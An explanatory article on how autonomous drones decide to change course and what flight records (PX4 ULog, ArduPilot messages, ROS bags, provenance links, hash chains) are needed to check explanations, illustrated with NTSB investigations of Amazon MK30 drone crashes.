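# Explaining why an autonomous drone changed course: flight records, generated explanations and how to check them

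## What happens between a drone detecting an obstacle and changing course?

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. An autonomous drone plans at least part of its own path. An operator gives it a destination or a list of points to visit, and software on the aircraft works out how to get there and avoid obstacles such as trees and cranes. When the drone leaves its planned route, the operator may want to know whether it is working properly. After a crash, an investigator will want to know what the software was responding to.

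The usual explanation for a change of course is a rationale, a human-readable statement such as "the drone turned left because a tree blocked the route". The turn results from a series of computations that the drone repeats several times a second. A manoeuvre's action chain is the set of linked records showing what the sensors detected, which path the software selected, what it commanded and what the aircraft flew. The number of links to record depends on how engineers built the software.

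### From a distance reading to a blocked route

Suppose a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, flies north at a height of 10 metres towards a point 30 metres away, and a tree stands 8 metres ahead. The drone first needs a distance. A lidar gets one by timing the return of a laser pulse. A stereo depth camera compares the images from two lenses that sit side by side. A near object shifts more between the two images than a far one, and the distance Z follows from

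Z = fB / δ

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and δ is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 400 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, a shift of 2.5 pixels puts the tree at 8 metres. An error of one pixel would put it at 5.7 or 13.3 metres instead. "A tree at eight metres" is therefore an estimate before any planning begins.

The software uses the drone's position and heading to work out where each reading lies in space. Many systems then store the result in an occupancy map, which divides the surroundings into small cubes. The map stores the probability that each cube is occupied, which rises when a reading ends in the cube and falls when one passes through it. The planner, the software that turns a goal and a map of obstacles into a path, checks whether the route passes through occupied cubes and searches for another route if it does.

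*A Safer Vision-based Autonomous Planning System for Quadrotor UAVs*, by Zhong, Li and colleagues, describes a system of this type that uses a camera to capture colour images and depth. Its planner uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to find a chain of control points through free space. It ranks candidate paths by F = g + λh, where g scores the smoothness of the curve, h is the distance left to the target and λ sets the balance between them. A second stage adjusts the curve to reduce the sum of a collision penalty and a smoothness penalty, within limits on speed and acceleration.

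That search doesn't require identifying the obstacle, because a cube counts as occupied whether it holds a branch, a wall or a false reading. Zhong and colleagues run a separate neural network on the colour images to find objects that may move, and its output includes information about each object's type. The path search uses the object's volume and predicted motion. If a rationale from such a system names a pedestrian, the name comes from the detector, and the planner would have steered the same way around an unnamed object of the same size and speed.

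### Desired, safe and flown positions in PX4

PX4 is open-source autopilot software that stabilises and steers a drone. PX4-Avoidance is a separate module that usually runs on a second computer aboard the drone, called the companion computer. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) used PX4-Avoidance to study unsafe flights in simulation. They distinguish three series of positions, all of which PX4 logs.

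PX4 calculates a desired waypoint, the next point the drone would fly to if it ignored obstacles. The module checks whether that point would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. If so, it returns a safe waypoint, which replaces the desired one. Each waypoint has three coordinates and a heading. The remaining series is the flown position, which the drone estimates from GPS and other sensors.

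In the example, the desired waypoint is (0, 30, 10), given as metres east, metres north and height. The module might return a safe waypoint of (−3, 6, 10), to the left of the tree. The desired waypoint stays fixed while the safe waypoints lead the drone past the trunk, and then the two match again. They start to differ before the flown track bends, so that difference marks the start of the detour better than the track does.

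The module offers two planners for this job. The global planner builds an occupancy map and searches it for a path, which takes more computing power and needs an accurate position and heading. The local planner, which PX4 describes as the most developed and most used, sorts recent distance readings by direction. Each cell of its histogram covers a patch of directions around the drone, and the planner compares the open ones by adding up costs:

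cost = yaw cost + pitch cost + velocity cost + obstacle cost

The yaw cost rises as a direction turns away from the goal to the left or right, and the pitch cost rises as it points above or below the goal. The velocity cost penalises sharp changes from the current motion, and the obstacle cost penalises closeness to obstacles. A short look-ahead search then extends the lowest-cost directions by several steps. The drone could not fly straight on because the tree was in the way, but it went left instead of over the top partly because of the weights, which someone set before take-off.

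The messages between the autopilot and the module contain little information. According to an older edition of PX4's *Path Planning Interface*, PX4 sends the desired path five times a second, and the module must reply more than twice a second. A waypoint reply holds a time, a position, a velocity and a heading with its rate of turn, but has no field for the obstacle or the directions the planner rejected. The local planner can send obstacle distances to PX4 in a separate message, but the costs stay on the companion computer unless someone arranges to save them.

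Several details of this exchange can mislead a person who reads the positions alone:

- A planner that does not support the current flight mode must send PX4's own setpoints straight back. (A setpoint is the position or velocity that the flight controller has to reach at a given moment.) Matching desired and safe waypoints can therefore mean that the route was clear, or that no planning took place.
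- If no reply arrives for more than half a second in an automatic mode, PX4 switches to Hold mode and the drone stops. An observer could easily take the stop for a reaction to an obstacle.
- With avoidance on, the drone ignores the speed in its mission plan. PX4's *Obstacle Avoidance* gives about 3 metres per second for the local planner and 1 to 1.5 for the global one, so slow flight need not mean that anything was near.
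- The drone that Khatiri and colleagues simulated has a single forward-facing stereo camera. It has to rotate to get a full view of a tight spot, and a change of heading may serve the camera more than the route.

Once the drone has a safe waypoint, it has to turn that waypoint into motion. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes this process for a multicopter as a cascade, in which each controller's output is the next one's target. The position controller uses the position error to set a target velocity, and the velocity controller uses the velocity error to set a target acceleration. The software converts that acceleration into a total thrust and a tilt, so a drone that needs to move left leans left. The attitude controller then turns the tilt into target rates of rotation, and the rate controller's output goes to a final stage that converts it into commands for the individual motors.

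PX4 meets the demand for vertical thrust first. If T is the maximum thrust and T_z the vertical part, the horizontal part cannot exceed √(T² − T_z²), so a drone that is climbing hard has less thrust left to move sideways. It may stray from its safe waypoints even though the planner chose them well, and wind can have the same effect. A rationale that cites only the planner's choice would then explain the turn but not why the drone came so close to the branches.

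### What has replaced the module

PX4 has archived PX4-Avoidance, which is no longer maintained. The current edition of PX4's *Path Planning Interface* advises against using the interface in any version of the autopilot, because its architecture made the code hard to maintain and extend. The code was still present in version 1.15. In January 2025 a developer proposed deleting it, explaining that most of the original contributors had left or moved to other work and that the leftover code might mislead newcomers. PX4 (2025) included the request in the notes of a public meeting. Sayan tried to build on the waypoint messages in version 1.16.0 and found that they were gone (*How to implement onboard workflow with PX4 version 1.16.0?*).

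PX4 now points developers to its ROS 2 Interface Library, parts of which it still labels experimental. ROS 2 is a widely used set of software tools for robots. The library lets a developer write a complete flight mode that runs on the companion computer and sends setpoints to the autopilot. It does not include an obstacle planner, and a PX4 developer told Sayan that no avoidance example existed for it because so much depends on the use case.

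PX4's *Collision Prevention* describes the more limited function that PX4 itself still offers. It works in Position mode, in which a person steers with the sticks. It stores the nearest distances in 72 sectors around the drone and slows or stops the aircraft before a collision. It can adjust the commanded direction slightly, with a suggested limit of 30 degrees to either side, but it does not plan a route around an obstacle. By default it also blocks movement towards any sector without sensor data, so it can stop a drone even when there is no obstacle.

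The change matters for explanation because the old module gave every PX4 drone that used it the same two series to compare. A flight mode written with the new library only has to send setpoints, and the team that writes it decides whether it also keeps the route it would have flown without the obstacle. PX4-Avoidance is still a convenient example, and researchers have continued to publish studies of it, but it doesn't necessarily describe how a new drone works.

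### Designs without a map

Some drones have no separate planner. Instead, a neural network takes in a depth image, and sometimes the direction of the goal, and outputs a velocity such as 2 metres per second forward and 1 to the left. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs resemble a skilled pilot's or score well in a simulator. Engineers can record the image, the version of the weights, the velocity command and the flown motion. They can also save the numbers that pass between the network's layers, which are a complete record of the computation. But nobody can read these numbers directly, because none is labelled "tree" or "route blocked". The network also never computes a desired waypoint that engineers could compare with a safe one.

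A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes images and text and outputs movements. *AerialVLA* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains one to fly to a target in a simulator. The model receives a front view and a downward view joined into one picture, and a text prompt with a description of the target and a rough hint such as "forward-right". It outputs three whole numbers from 0 to 98, which the software converts into a forward distance of up to 5 metres, a climb or descent of up to 5 metres and a turn, and then into a velocity command. In the output "00 49 49 LAND", the zero means no forward movement, and 49, the middle of the range, means no climb and no turn. A flight record can include the picture, the prompt, the three numbers and the resulting velocity. The model uses no map or memory of earlier pictures, and it doesn't output a written reason.

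Someone explaining a drone's flight could easily mistake a rule used to select its training data for the reason it flew as it did. In some of the recorded flights from which Xu and colleagues drew their training data, the target lay far to one side and the pilot flew straight on. The researchers kept those moments only if an obstacle stood within 20 metres on that side, since flying straight was then a sensible way to avoid it. If the trained model flies straight past a turning, it would be wrong to explain that it measured an obstacle within 20 metres to the side, because the model receives no side-facing depth measurement in flight.

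Other VLAs also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before or alongside the movement. This text adds a readable item to the record. Experiments are needed to test whether it steers the flight, but the system's layout gives some indication. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier racing-drone system, CognitiveDrone, in which a second model reasons at a lower rate, separately from the fast control loop. The system can send several commands for each piece of reasoning, so a sentence from the second model may be older than the movement it appears to explain.

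### Faithful, true and plausible

A rationale can be judged in three separate ways. It is faithful if it describes what produced the action in the system, true if its claims about the drone's surroundings are correct, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. People tend to expect a rationale to have all three properties, and it often does when the drone makes an ordinary detour round a tree.

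In this invented flight, the drone's map, its actual surroundings and the operator's information all differ. The drone is crossing an open field when it turns left. Low sun on its stereo camera has caused a false distance reading, so the map marks a patch 4 metres ahead as occupied where there is only air. A thin wire does cross the route 60 metres further on, far beyond the camera's range. The operator has been watching an empty field on video from another camera, and has a chart that doesn't show the wire.

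The explanation "The drone turned left because an object blocked the route 4 metres ahead" is faithful, because a patch marked as occupied made the planner replace the waypoint. But there was no object, and the operator, who saw empty air, does not believe the explanation.

The explanation "The drone turned left because a wire crossed the route 60 metres ahead" is correct about the wire but wrong about the reason for the turn, because the planner had no data on the wire. The operator rejects this explanation too, after finding no wire on the video or the chart.

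There was no bird, and the planner's map never contained one. But the operator immediately accepts the explanation "The drone turned left because a bird flew across its path", because birds are common over fields and easy to miss on video.

A small change of wording would correct the faithful sentence: "The drone turned left because its map showed an object 4 metres ahead." This version gives the same cause without making a false claim about the field, and it shows the operator where to look for the fault. The operator could rule out the wire and the bird as causes by comparing each explanation with the planner's records. That comparison would not show that the object was a false reading, because the records contain the same error. Detecting it would take a second sensor or a walk across the field.

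## What must be recorded to reconstruct a change of course?

An operator can compare an explanation with the planner's records only if the drone has kept them. Most drones keep a flight log. Saffo, Leventidis and colleagues (2020), in *Data Comets*, studied logs from the PX4 autopilot and found that a log may contain over 3,000 attributes, from thrust to GPS jamming. Even a log that large may not record when the planner chose a detour, because the planner often runs on a different computer from the autopilot.

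### PX4's flight log

PX4 writes its logs in a format called ULog. According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, a file starts with a short header that gives the time logging began. A definitions section then describes the layout of each message so that other programs can read it. The rest of the file is data, much of it from uORB, the system PX4's modules use to pass messages to one another. uORB sorts messages into named topics, such as `vehicle_local_position` for the drone's estimated position, and each entry has a timestamp in microseconds. PX4 logs some topics a few times per flight and others several hundred times a second.

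The definitions section also records the version of the autopilot's code (`ver_sw`), the circuit board (`ver_hw`) and the individual aircraft (`sys_uuid`). Parameter messages list the drone's settings when logging starts. If a setting changes in flight, PX4 logs the new value without its own timestamp, so a reader has to date the change from the surrounding messages.

Two topics matter most for a detour. PX4's *VehicleTrajectoryWaypoint (UORB message)* describes `vehicle_trajectory_waypoint_desired`, which carries the desired waypoints to the avoidance module, and `vehicle_trajectory_waypoint`, which returns the adjusted ones. PX4's *TrajectoryWaypoint (UORB message)* lists the fields of each point, including position, velocity, acceleration, heading (`yaw`) and whether the point is valid (`point_valid`). PX4 exchanged these messages with the companion computer only when the parameter `COM_OBS_AVOID`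 was set to 1. If both topics contain the same waypoints, an investigator can check that parameter to see whether avoidance was switched on. Logs from recent PX4 versions won't have either topic because PX4 has removed the interface.

PX4 has a separate topic for distances to nearby obstacles, described in *ObstacleDistance (UORB message)*. Its main field, `distances`, holds 72 numbers in centimetres, one for each direction around the drone. If the 72 sectors cover the full circle, each is 5 degrees wide, or about 0.8 metres at a range of 9 metres. The number doesn't show whether the obstacle fills that width or is a thin pole. PX4 also reserves two values: one unit above the sensor's maximum range means no obstacle is present, and 65,535 means the distance is unknown. A reader who confused the two would mistake a direction the sensor never covered for an open one.

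For a single range sensor, PX4's *DistanceSensor (UORB message)* adds a `variance` and a `signal_quality` from 0 to 100 per cent. These describe how good the reading was, not how confident a detector was that the object is a tree. A low sun could in principle produce a false distance with a good quality score.

### ArduPilot's avoidance messages

ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can plan a detour itself, so its log records more of the decision. ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages* lists the log's fields in a separate edition for each type of vehicle, and the Plane edition includes messages from two path planners.

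The BendyRuler planner probes the directions around the vehicle for one that is clear and leads towards the destination. Its message, `OABR`, records the destination (`DLt`, `DLg` and `DAlt`), the intermediate point chosen to avoid the obstacle (`OLt`, `OLg` and `OAlt`), the best heading (`DYaw`) and the margin in metres between the path on that heading and the obstacle (`Mar`). Because each entry holds both the destination and the intermediate point, the reader doesn't have to match two series by time. `RChg` is true when the planner kept its last calculated bearing instead of changing to a new one. In that case the obstacle now in front of the drone may not explain its heading, and the reader has to go back to an earlier entry.

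ArduPilot's other planner uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network of points. It plans around fences, which are boundaries the operator sets in advance, so a detour recorded in its log message, `OADJ`, may have nothing to do with the sensors. Another message, `OAVG`, stores the points of the network the planner searched, with a version number that increases whenever the software rebuilds the network. This is close to a record of the map at the moment of decision, but `OADJ` has no field for the version number, so the reader has to work out from the timestamps which network the planner used.

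Several other messages help to separate the causes of a manoeuvre:

- `SA`, from a function called Simple Avoidance, gives the drone's intended velocity before and after avoidance changed it, and shows whether the vehicle was backing away.
- `PRX` gives the nearest distance in eight sectors around the vehicle, for each of five layers from steeply down to steeply up. A 45-degree sector is about 7 metres wide at a range of 9 metres, so this is a much coarser picture than PX4's.
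- `PSCN`, `PSCE` and `PSCD` give the target and actual position, velocity and acceleration towards north, east and down. If the target moved left and the aircraft followed, the turn was commanded. If only the aircraft moved, the cause was something else, such as wind.
- `NKF2` includes estimates of the wind towards north and east.
- `MODE` has a field, `Rsn`, with a numbered reason for each change of flight mode: 2 is a command from the ground station, 10 a breached fence and 14 avoidance.

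The last of these explicitly records a cause, which is rare in a flight log. But it applies only when the flight mode changes, and a drone can fly around a tree during a mission without leaving its mission mode.

Logs in both formats can have missing data. ULog marks a gap with a dropout message that gives the gap's length in milliseconds. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* points to a count of missed entries, `DSF.Dp`, and describes settings that cap the logging rate to keep files small. Neither the gap's length nor the count shows which messages are missing. When a log shows no replaced waypoint, an investigator should check for a gap before concluding that the planner did nothing.

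### Recording the companion computer

A planner on a companion computer usually runs under the Robot Operating System (ROS). ROS programs exchange messages on named topics, much as PX4's modules do. A recording tool saves the messages on selected topics to a file called a bag, along with each message's arrival time. Many messages also have a header containing the coordinate frame and a `stamp`, which is normally the time of the original measurement.

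ROS's *px4 msgs* describes a package that makes PX4's messages available as ROS 2 topics, so a single bag can hold the autopilot's position and the planner's output. PX4 publishes these messages on a "best-effort" basis, so the system does not resend lost ones. A program with incompatible settings receives no messages, and the developer may not notice until after the flight.

ROS has standard message types for much of what a flight log leaves out. `sensor_msgs/Image` holds a camera image, and `nav_msgs/Path` holds a planned route. `vision_msgs/Detection3D` holds a box around a detected object and a list of possible classes, each with a `class_id` and a `score`. But the detector and the planner have to publish these messages, and someone has to select the topics for recording. If a planner keeps its costs only in memory, the bag file won't contain them.

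Other parts of the aircraft may hold more evidence. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (Kumar and Kothari, 2023) notes that many GPS receivers store positions in their own memory, which helps when someone has turned off logging on the flight controller. Cameras and other payloads may also have separate storage. These sources can confirm where the drone went, and a video may show the obstacle, but none of them records the planner's choice.

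### What the usual logs leave out

The most serious omission is often the map as it stood when the planner chose the new course, because the map keeps changing afterwards. In the example of the false reading over the open field, new readings may clear that patch as the drone flies past, and the map may show open air there by the time the drone lands. An investigator with only the final map would find no reason for the turn.

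The detector's input and output must be recorded for a similar reason. If a log has the entry "pedestrian, 8 metres", an investigator needs the image to check whether a person was there, and the score to tell whether the detector rated that answer at 0.95 or at 0.51, with "signpost" scoring almost as high.

Logs also tend to keep only the chosen route, without the costs that made the drone go left rather than over the tree. If going left cost 3.1 and going over cost 3.2, a slightly different weight would have sent the drone over the tree. If going over cost 9.0, left was the clear choice, but the flown track would look the same in both cases.

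Flight records usually identify the autopilot's software better than the planner's. ULog identifies the autopilot's code and settings, but the format doesn't require a record of the planner's version on the companion computer, its cost weights or, if it uses a neural network, the file of network weights. A team can save these once, before take-off, using almost no storage. They may still not be enough to reproduce the decision. Khatiri and colleagues found that a simulated drone sometimes took different paths around the same obstacles from one run to the next, because of randomness in parts of the software, sensors and simulator. If a planner draws random numbers, its record should include the seed, the starting value from which the software generates them.

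Even a log with all of this may not record which detection led to which decision. Readers usually infer the link from timing. If an obstacle appeared just before the turn, they assume it caused the turn. That inference fails when several things happen close together.

### Linking a decision to its inputs

The simplest remedy is to give every record an identifier and have each later record list the identifiers of the data it came from. For example, the software numbers each new version of the map, and when the planner replaces a waypoint, it saves that version number with its decision.

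Existing systems do this in places. A ROS program that finds objects in an image commonly copies the image's `stamp` into its output, so that a reader can match the detection to the exact image. PX4's *uORB Message Reference* describes the topic `ekf2_timestamps` as a record of the times of the sensor inputs that PX4's position estimator used. The topic is meant to let developers replay the estimator with the same data. A planner could publish a similar list, but a map combines many images, so each map would need more than one timestamp.

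The following record is an invented example. In its coordinate frame, x points forward, y left and z up, all in metres. The drone flies along x at 5 metres per second, at a height of 10 metres.

| ID | Time (s) | Drone's x (m) | Event | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12.10 | 55.5 | Wind estimate shows a gust | no link recorded |
| E2 | 12.40 | 57.0 | Occupied cells appear in the map 9 m ahead, at x = 66 | no link recorded |
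| E3 | 12.45 | 57.25 | Safe waypoint (66, 4, 10) replaces desired waypoint (70, 0, 10) | E2 |
| E4 | 12.50 | 57.5 | Setpoint changes | E3 |

Starting from the changed setpoint, a reader can follow the last column back from E4 to E3 and then to E2. The safe waypoint lies 8.75 metres ahead of the drone and 4 metres to the left, so the new direction is about 25 degrees left of the old one. The gust came first and could also have pushed the drone sideways, but the planner's record does not list it as an input. This omission is evidence that the planner did not use the wind estimate only if the software lists every input the planner reads. If developers had linked map updates but forgotten wind, the table would look the same even if the planner had used the wind estimate.

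The record has no object class, so it doesn't show what occupied the cells at x = 66. E2 has no link to a depth image either, so the change of course can be traced back only as far as the map. A fuller record would add the depth image, the costs of the rejected directions and the positions flown after 12.50 seconds.

A column of links is enough for four rows, but a real flight produces thousands of records, each with many inputs. Engineers can store these as a provenance graph, a network that shows where each piece of data came from. W3C PROV, a standard for such graphs, separates entities, such as a version of the map, from activities, such as one planning cycle. In PROV, the planning cycle "used" the map, and the safe waypoint "was generated by" the planning cycle. A third category, agents, covers whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, such as the planner's software or the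 person who set its weights.

These links record which data went into a decision, but some of that data may not have affected it. For example, the planner may have read a map with 500 occupied cells when only 6 of them lay across the route. A link to the whole map is correct but doesn't identify those 6. To narrow this down, the planner can also save the cells that made it reject the straight route. Even then, no log can show whether the drone would have turned without those cells, because a log covers only the flight that happened.

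### Matching the clocks

In the constructed record, E2 and E3 would come from the companion computer, and E1 and E4 from the autopilot. Each computer has its own clock. PX4 and ArduPilot both count time from when the autopilot started, while a companion computer normally uses the date and time of day. ArduPilot logs an `RTC` message that pairs its time since startup with the date and time of day, and gives the source of that date and time, such as GPS.

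Suppose the companion computer's times are 0.1 seconds late after conversion. The waypoint replacement would move to 12.55 seconds, so the setpoint would seem to change 0.05 seconds before the planner chose a new waypoint. The identifiers would still show the right order, because E4 names E3 as its source. But the gust has no link to the other rows, so the reader needs clocks that agree to tell how long before the map update the gust arrived.

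Two computers can measure the difference by exchanging messages. The companion computer sends a message at time t₁ on its own clock, the autopilot replies with its time t₂, and the reply arrives at t₃. If the message takes as long to go out as to come back, the autopilot's clock differs from the companion's by

offset = t₂ − (t₁ + t₃) / 2

With t₁ = 100.000, t₂ = 12.404 and t₃ = 100.008 seconds, the offset is −87.600 seconds. The two journeys may take different times, but the error can't exceed half the round trip, which here is 4 milliseconds. The computers have to repeat the exchange during the flight because their clocks drift. A 20 parts per million difference in clock rate, which is ordinary for the quartz crystals in cheap electronics, adds up to 24 milliseconds in 20 minutes.

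Even when the clocks agree, a timestamp may mark the wrong event. A camera image may get its timestamp when the shutter opens or when the file reaches the computer, and those can be tens of milliseconds apart. Messages can also be logged too infrequently. PX4 logs five waypoint messages a second, so a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers a metre between messages. Messages that far apart can't show the 0.05-second steps in the table, so the software would have to log each event when it happens.

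### Storing images and maps

One reason to leave out images and maps is their size. Saffo and colleagues put the logs of a five-minute flight at over 30 megabytes without video. A depth image of 640 by 480 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, takes 0.61 megabytes. Recording 30 of these a second for five minutes produces 5.5 gigabytes, roughly 180 times as much as the logs.

Maps can be as large. A space 40 metres long, 40 metres wide and 10 metres high, divided into 20-centimetre cubes, has 2 million cubes. At one byte each, a full copy takes 2 megabytes, and ten copies a second would fill 6 gigabytes in five minutes. Most cubes don't change between updates, so the software can save only the ones that do. If 2,000 cubes change each time and each needs five bytes for its position and new value, an update takes 10 kilobytes, and the stream is about the size of the ordinary log. To rebuild the map,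 a reader then has to start from a full copy and apply every change in order. One lost update would make the later maps wrong, so the software should save a fresh copy every few seconds.

Recording the cost terms for rejected routes takes comparatively little storage. A planner that compares 1,800 directions and saves four cost terms for each, at four bytes a term, produces 29 kilobytes per decision. At ten decisions a second, that comes to 86 megabytes in five minutes.

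Engineers can also save images only around important moments. The computer keeps the last 10 seconds of depth images in memory, which takes 184 megabytes, and writes them to permanent storage when the planner replaces a waypoint. This works well for detours, but if the drone fails to detect a wire and flies into it, the planner doesn't replace a waypoint and the images aren't saved. An impact or a takeover by the pilot should also trigger the save.

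*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) presents an explanation system for a wheeled robot that helps in the home. The paper argues that robots should continuously log key events in sensing, decision-making and movement, because general records can help explain factors that nobody anticipated. It also acknowledges that the robot's own data limit the quality of any explanation. For a drone, a reasonable compromise is to record events, links and costs throughout the flight and keep full images only around the triggers.

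### Making later changes detectable

After an accident, the people who hold the log may be embarrassed by what is in it, so an investigator needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string. Any change to the data almost certainly produces a different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data that produces the same string.

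In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the current record, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone altered E2 after the flight to place the occupied cells 19 metres ahead, its hash would no longer match, and neither would those of E3 and E4. With a common function such as SHA-256, each hash takes 32 bytes. The chain can also include the hash of an image stored elsewhere. The operator can then delete the image to protect a bystander's privacy without breaking the chain, although nobody can check the image afterwards.

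Anyone who controls the whole file can defeat a hash chain by changing a record and recalculating every hash after it. The drone can prevent this by sending the latest hash to an outside party during the flight, or by signing it with a secret key held in protected hardware. Sending hashes regularly also helps reveal missing records when a log stops early. The shortened chain is still valid, whether someone deleted the last ten seconds or a crash cut the power. If the outside party holds a later hash than any in the file, records are missing.

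PX4 defines no ULog message for hashes or signatures. A developer could add one without breaking existing software, since the specification requires programs that read ULog files to ignore messages they don't recognise. The format lets PX4 append crash data to a finished log, which changes a flag and an offset near the start of the file. A hash of the whole file made before this legitimate change would no longer match, but hashing the records one by one avoids that false alarm.

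None of this shows that the records were accurate when the drone wrote them. A hash can reveal later changes to the record of the false obstacle over the open field, but it can't reveal that the obstacle was false.

### Proposals for a standard record

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", like the flight data recorder on an airliner. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need these records to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so establish who was responsible. In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and others published a draft open standard for ethical black boxes in social robots, which are designed to interact with people.

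It is difficult to decide which of a drone's internal data are relevant. A recorder could save the planner's status as "avoiding obstacle" ten times a second and meet the general description, yet an investigator would learn little about why the drone went left. The recorder would also need to save the map version and the planner's costs, and these differ between planners. A standard that lists exact fields may therefore not fit every design, but if manufacturers choose the fields themselves, their logs may be impossible to compare.

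A more detailed proposal comes from Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*. They deal with software agents built on language models, which plan a task in several steps and use tools such as search engines. Their "Minimal Explanation Packet" is a single record for each decision. It contains:

- a summary of the plan, with the main decision points and the alternatives that the agent rejected
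- references to the evidence, with hashes
- the inputs, outputs and errors of each tool
- any safety rules that came into play and any signs of unequal treatment between groups of people
- signatures and timestamps
- estimates of the energy and computing used, where the system can measure them.

Much of this would suit a drone. The evidence would be the depth images and the map version, the planner would replace the tool, and the rejected alternatives would be the other directions. But in Raza and colleagues' example packet, the list of rejected alternatives contains only the name of a search tool, with no score or reason. A drone's packet would also need the planner's score for each direction. Otherwise it could show that the planner had considered flying over the tree but not why it rejected that option.

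Raza and colleagues also propose checking the packet before the agent's decision takes effect. Software checks the signatures, compares the hashes with the stored records and tests whether the plan agrees with what the agent did. If a check fails, the system alerts a person and reverses the action. They have not tested the packet in a working system, and a drone could not use these checks in this form because it would have to turn first and complete its packet afterwards. In the constructed record, the setpoint changes when the drone is 8.5 metres from the occupied cells, which it would reach in 1.7 seconds if it flew straight on.

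## What have crash investigations learned from drone records, and what do the rules require?

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents and determines their probable causes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules. The NTSB's investigations of drone crashes in Arizona, Oregon and Florida show how much investigators can learn from a drone's records and what they tend to lack.

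### Two drones and one crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same mobile crane near Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports, an independent website that republishes the agency's records, has the NTSB's account of each flight. The table gives heights in feet above sea level, and 1,218 feet was about 200 feet above the ground.

| | First drone | Second drone |
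|---|---|---|
| Left the delivery centre, heading north | 09:47:24 | 09:56:25 |
| Turned east | 09:48:08, at 1,202 ft | 09:57:30, at 1,206 ft |
| Started to descend | no descent recorded | 09:58:04, at 1,218 ft |
| Data ended | 09:49:03, at 1,218 ft | 09:58:08, at 1,073 ft |
| Position when data ended | about 150 ft west of the crane | about 160 ft east of the crane |

The first drone's track runs east for 55 seconds with no detour, and the last recorded height matched the planned 200 feet above the ground. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives the MK30's top cruising speed as 73 miles per hour. At that speed, the drone would cover the last 150 feet in 1.4 seconds, or less if the crane's boom extended towards it.

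The heights are harder to reconcile. The crane operator estimated that the drones struck the boom 150 to 165 feet above the ground, at least 35 feet below the first drone's last recorded height. Even in free fall, a drone would drop only about 32 feet in 1.4 seconds, so either one of the heights is wrong or the drone was flying more slowly than its top speed.

The NTSB's text does not mention obstacle detection. The first drone would have left the same track if its sensors had missed the boom, or if they had detected it but the planner had still treated the route as clear. The planner could also have ordered a turn in the last second, after the data ended. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need the sensor readings, the map and the planner's output.

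The second drone's track also does not show whether it hit the crane's boom and fell or descended deliberately, perhaps to avoid the crane. According to NTSB Reports, it descended 145 feet in its last four seconds of data, and the last point lies beyond the crane. At 73 miles per hour, it would cover about 430 feet in four seconds, so it could have started down 270 feet before the crane. A log of commanded heights would help to show whether the descent was deliberate.

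Amazon told the NTSB that ground crews normally scan the area from rooftops twice a day. That morning they scanned at about 06:58 and found nothing in the way. The crane went up after the scan, between 07:30 and 08:00, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The second drone left more than seven minutes after the first one's data ended, but in its account the NTSB does not say whether anyone at Amazon had noticed the loss by then.

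After its own review, Amazon said it was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology was at fault, according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. But the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

Amazon could be right if the design relied on ground crews to find cranes, because the drones would then have worked as intended. However, FLYING describes the MK30 as designed to make a "safe contingent landing" when it meets unexpected obstacles. If that function was supposed to work on this part of the route, Amazon's claim depends on detection records that the NTSB's account does not include.

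Neither investigation has produced a final report. NTSB Reports lists both at the "Factual report" stage, with no probable cause. Its description of the first drone's track is the same as the preliminary one that Unmanned Airspace quoted in October 2025.

### A false altitude in Oregon

On 16 December 2024, two MK30s lost power in flight and crashed at Amazon's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. The NTSB's finding for one of them, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The finding does not identify a sensor or mention rain.

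Most of the familiar details come from a Bloomberg article based on NTSB documents, published in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The first drone was 217 feet up when it cut power to its six propellers. The second did the same four minutes later, at 183 feet. Bloomberg reported that faulty lidar readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed and shut down the propellers. This fits the probable cause and explains how a wrong altitude reading could stop the motors.

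Bloomberg also reported that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. But according to FLYING, the NTSB found in its final report that there was no rain in the area that day. The official record doesn't resolve the conflict, because it lists visual flying conditions, which are compatible with light rain. The evidence supports the false altitude, but it doesn't establish rain as a cause of the crash.

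The article also criticised the drone's design. Earlier models had "squat switches", metal prongs that confirmed a landing by physical contact, but Amazon had removed them from the MK30, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, according to a summary on Slashdot. If the replacement relied on the same altitude reading, it would have failed when that reading did.

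Amazon also told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were not the primary reason it paused commercial delivery flights in January 2025. FLYING reports that the company was concerned about dust interfering with the altitude sensors, a problem it had found in Arizona. Amazon did not dispute in either reply that the altitude was wrong.

Going by Bloomberg's account, software that explained its own actions might have reported, "The propellers stopped because the drone had landed." This explanation would be faithful, since the software stopped the propellers because it had registered a landing, but it would be false because the drone was 217 feet up.

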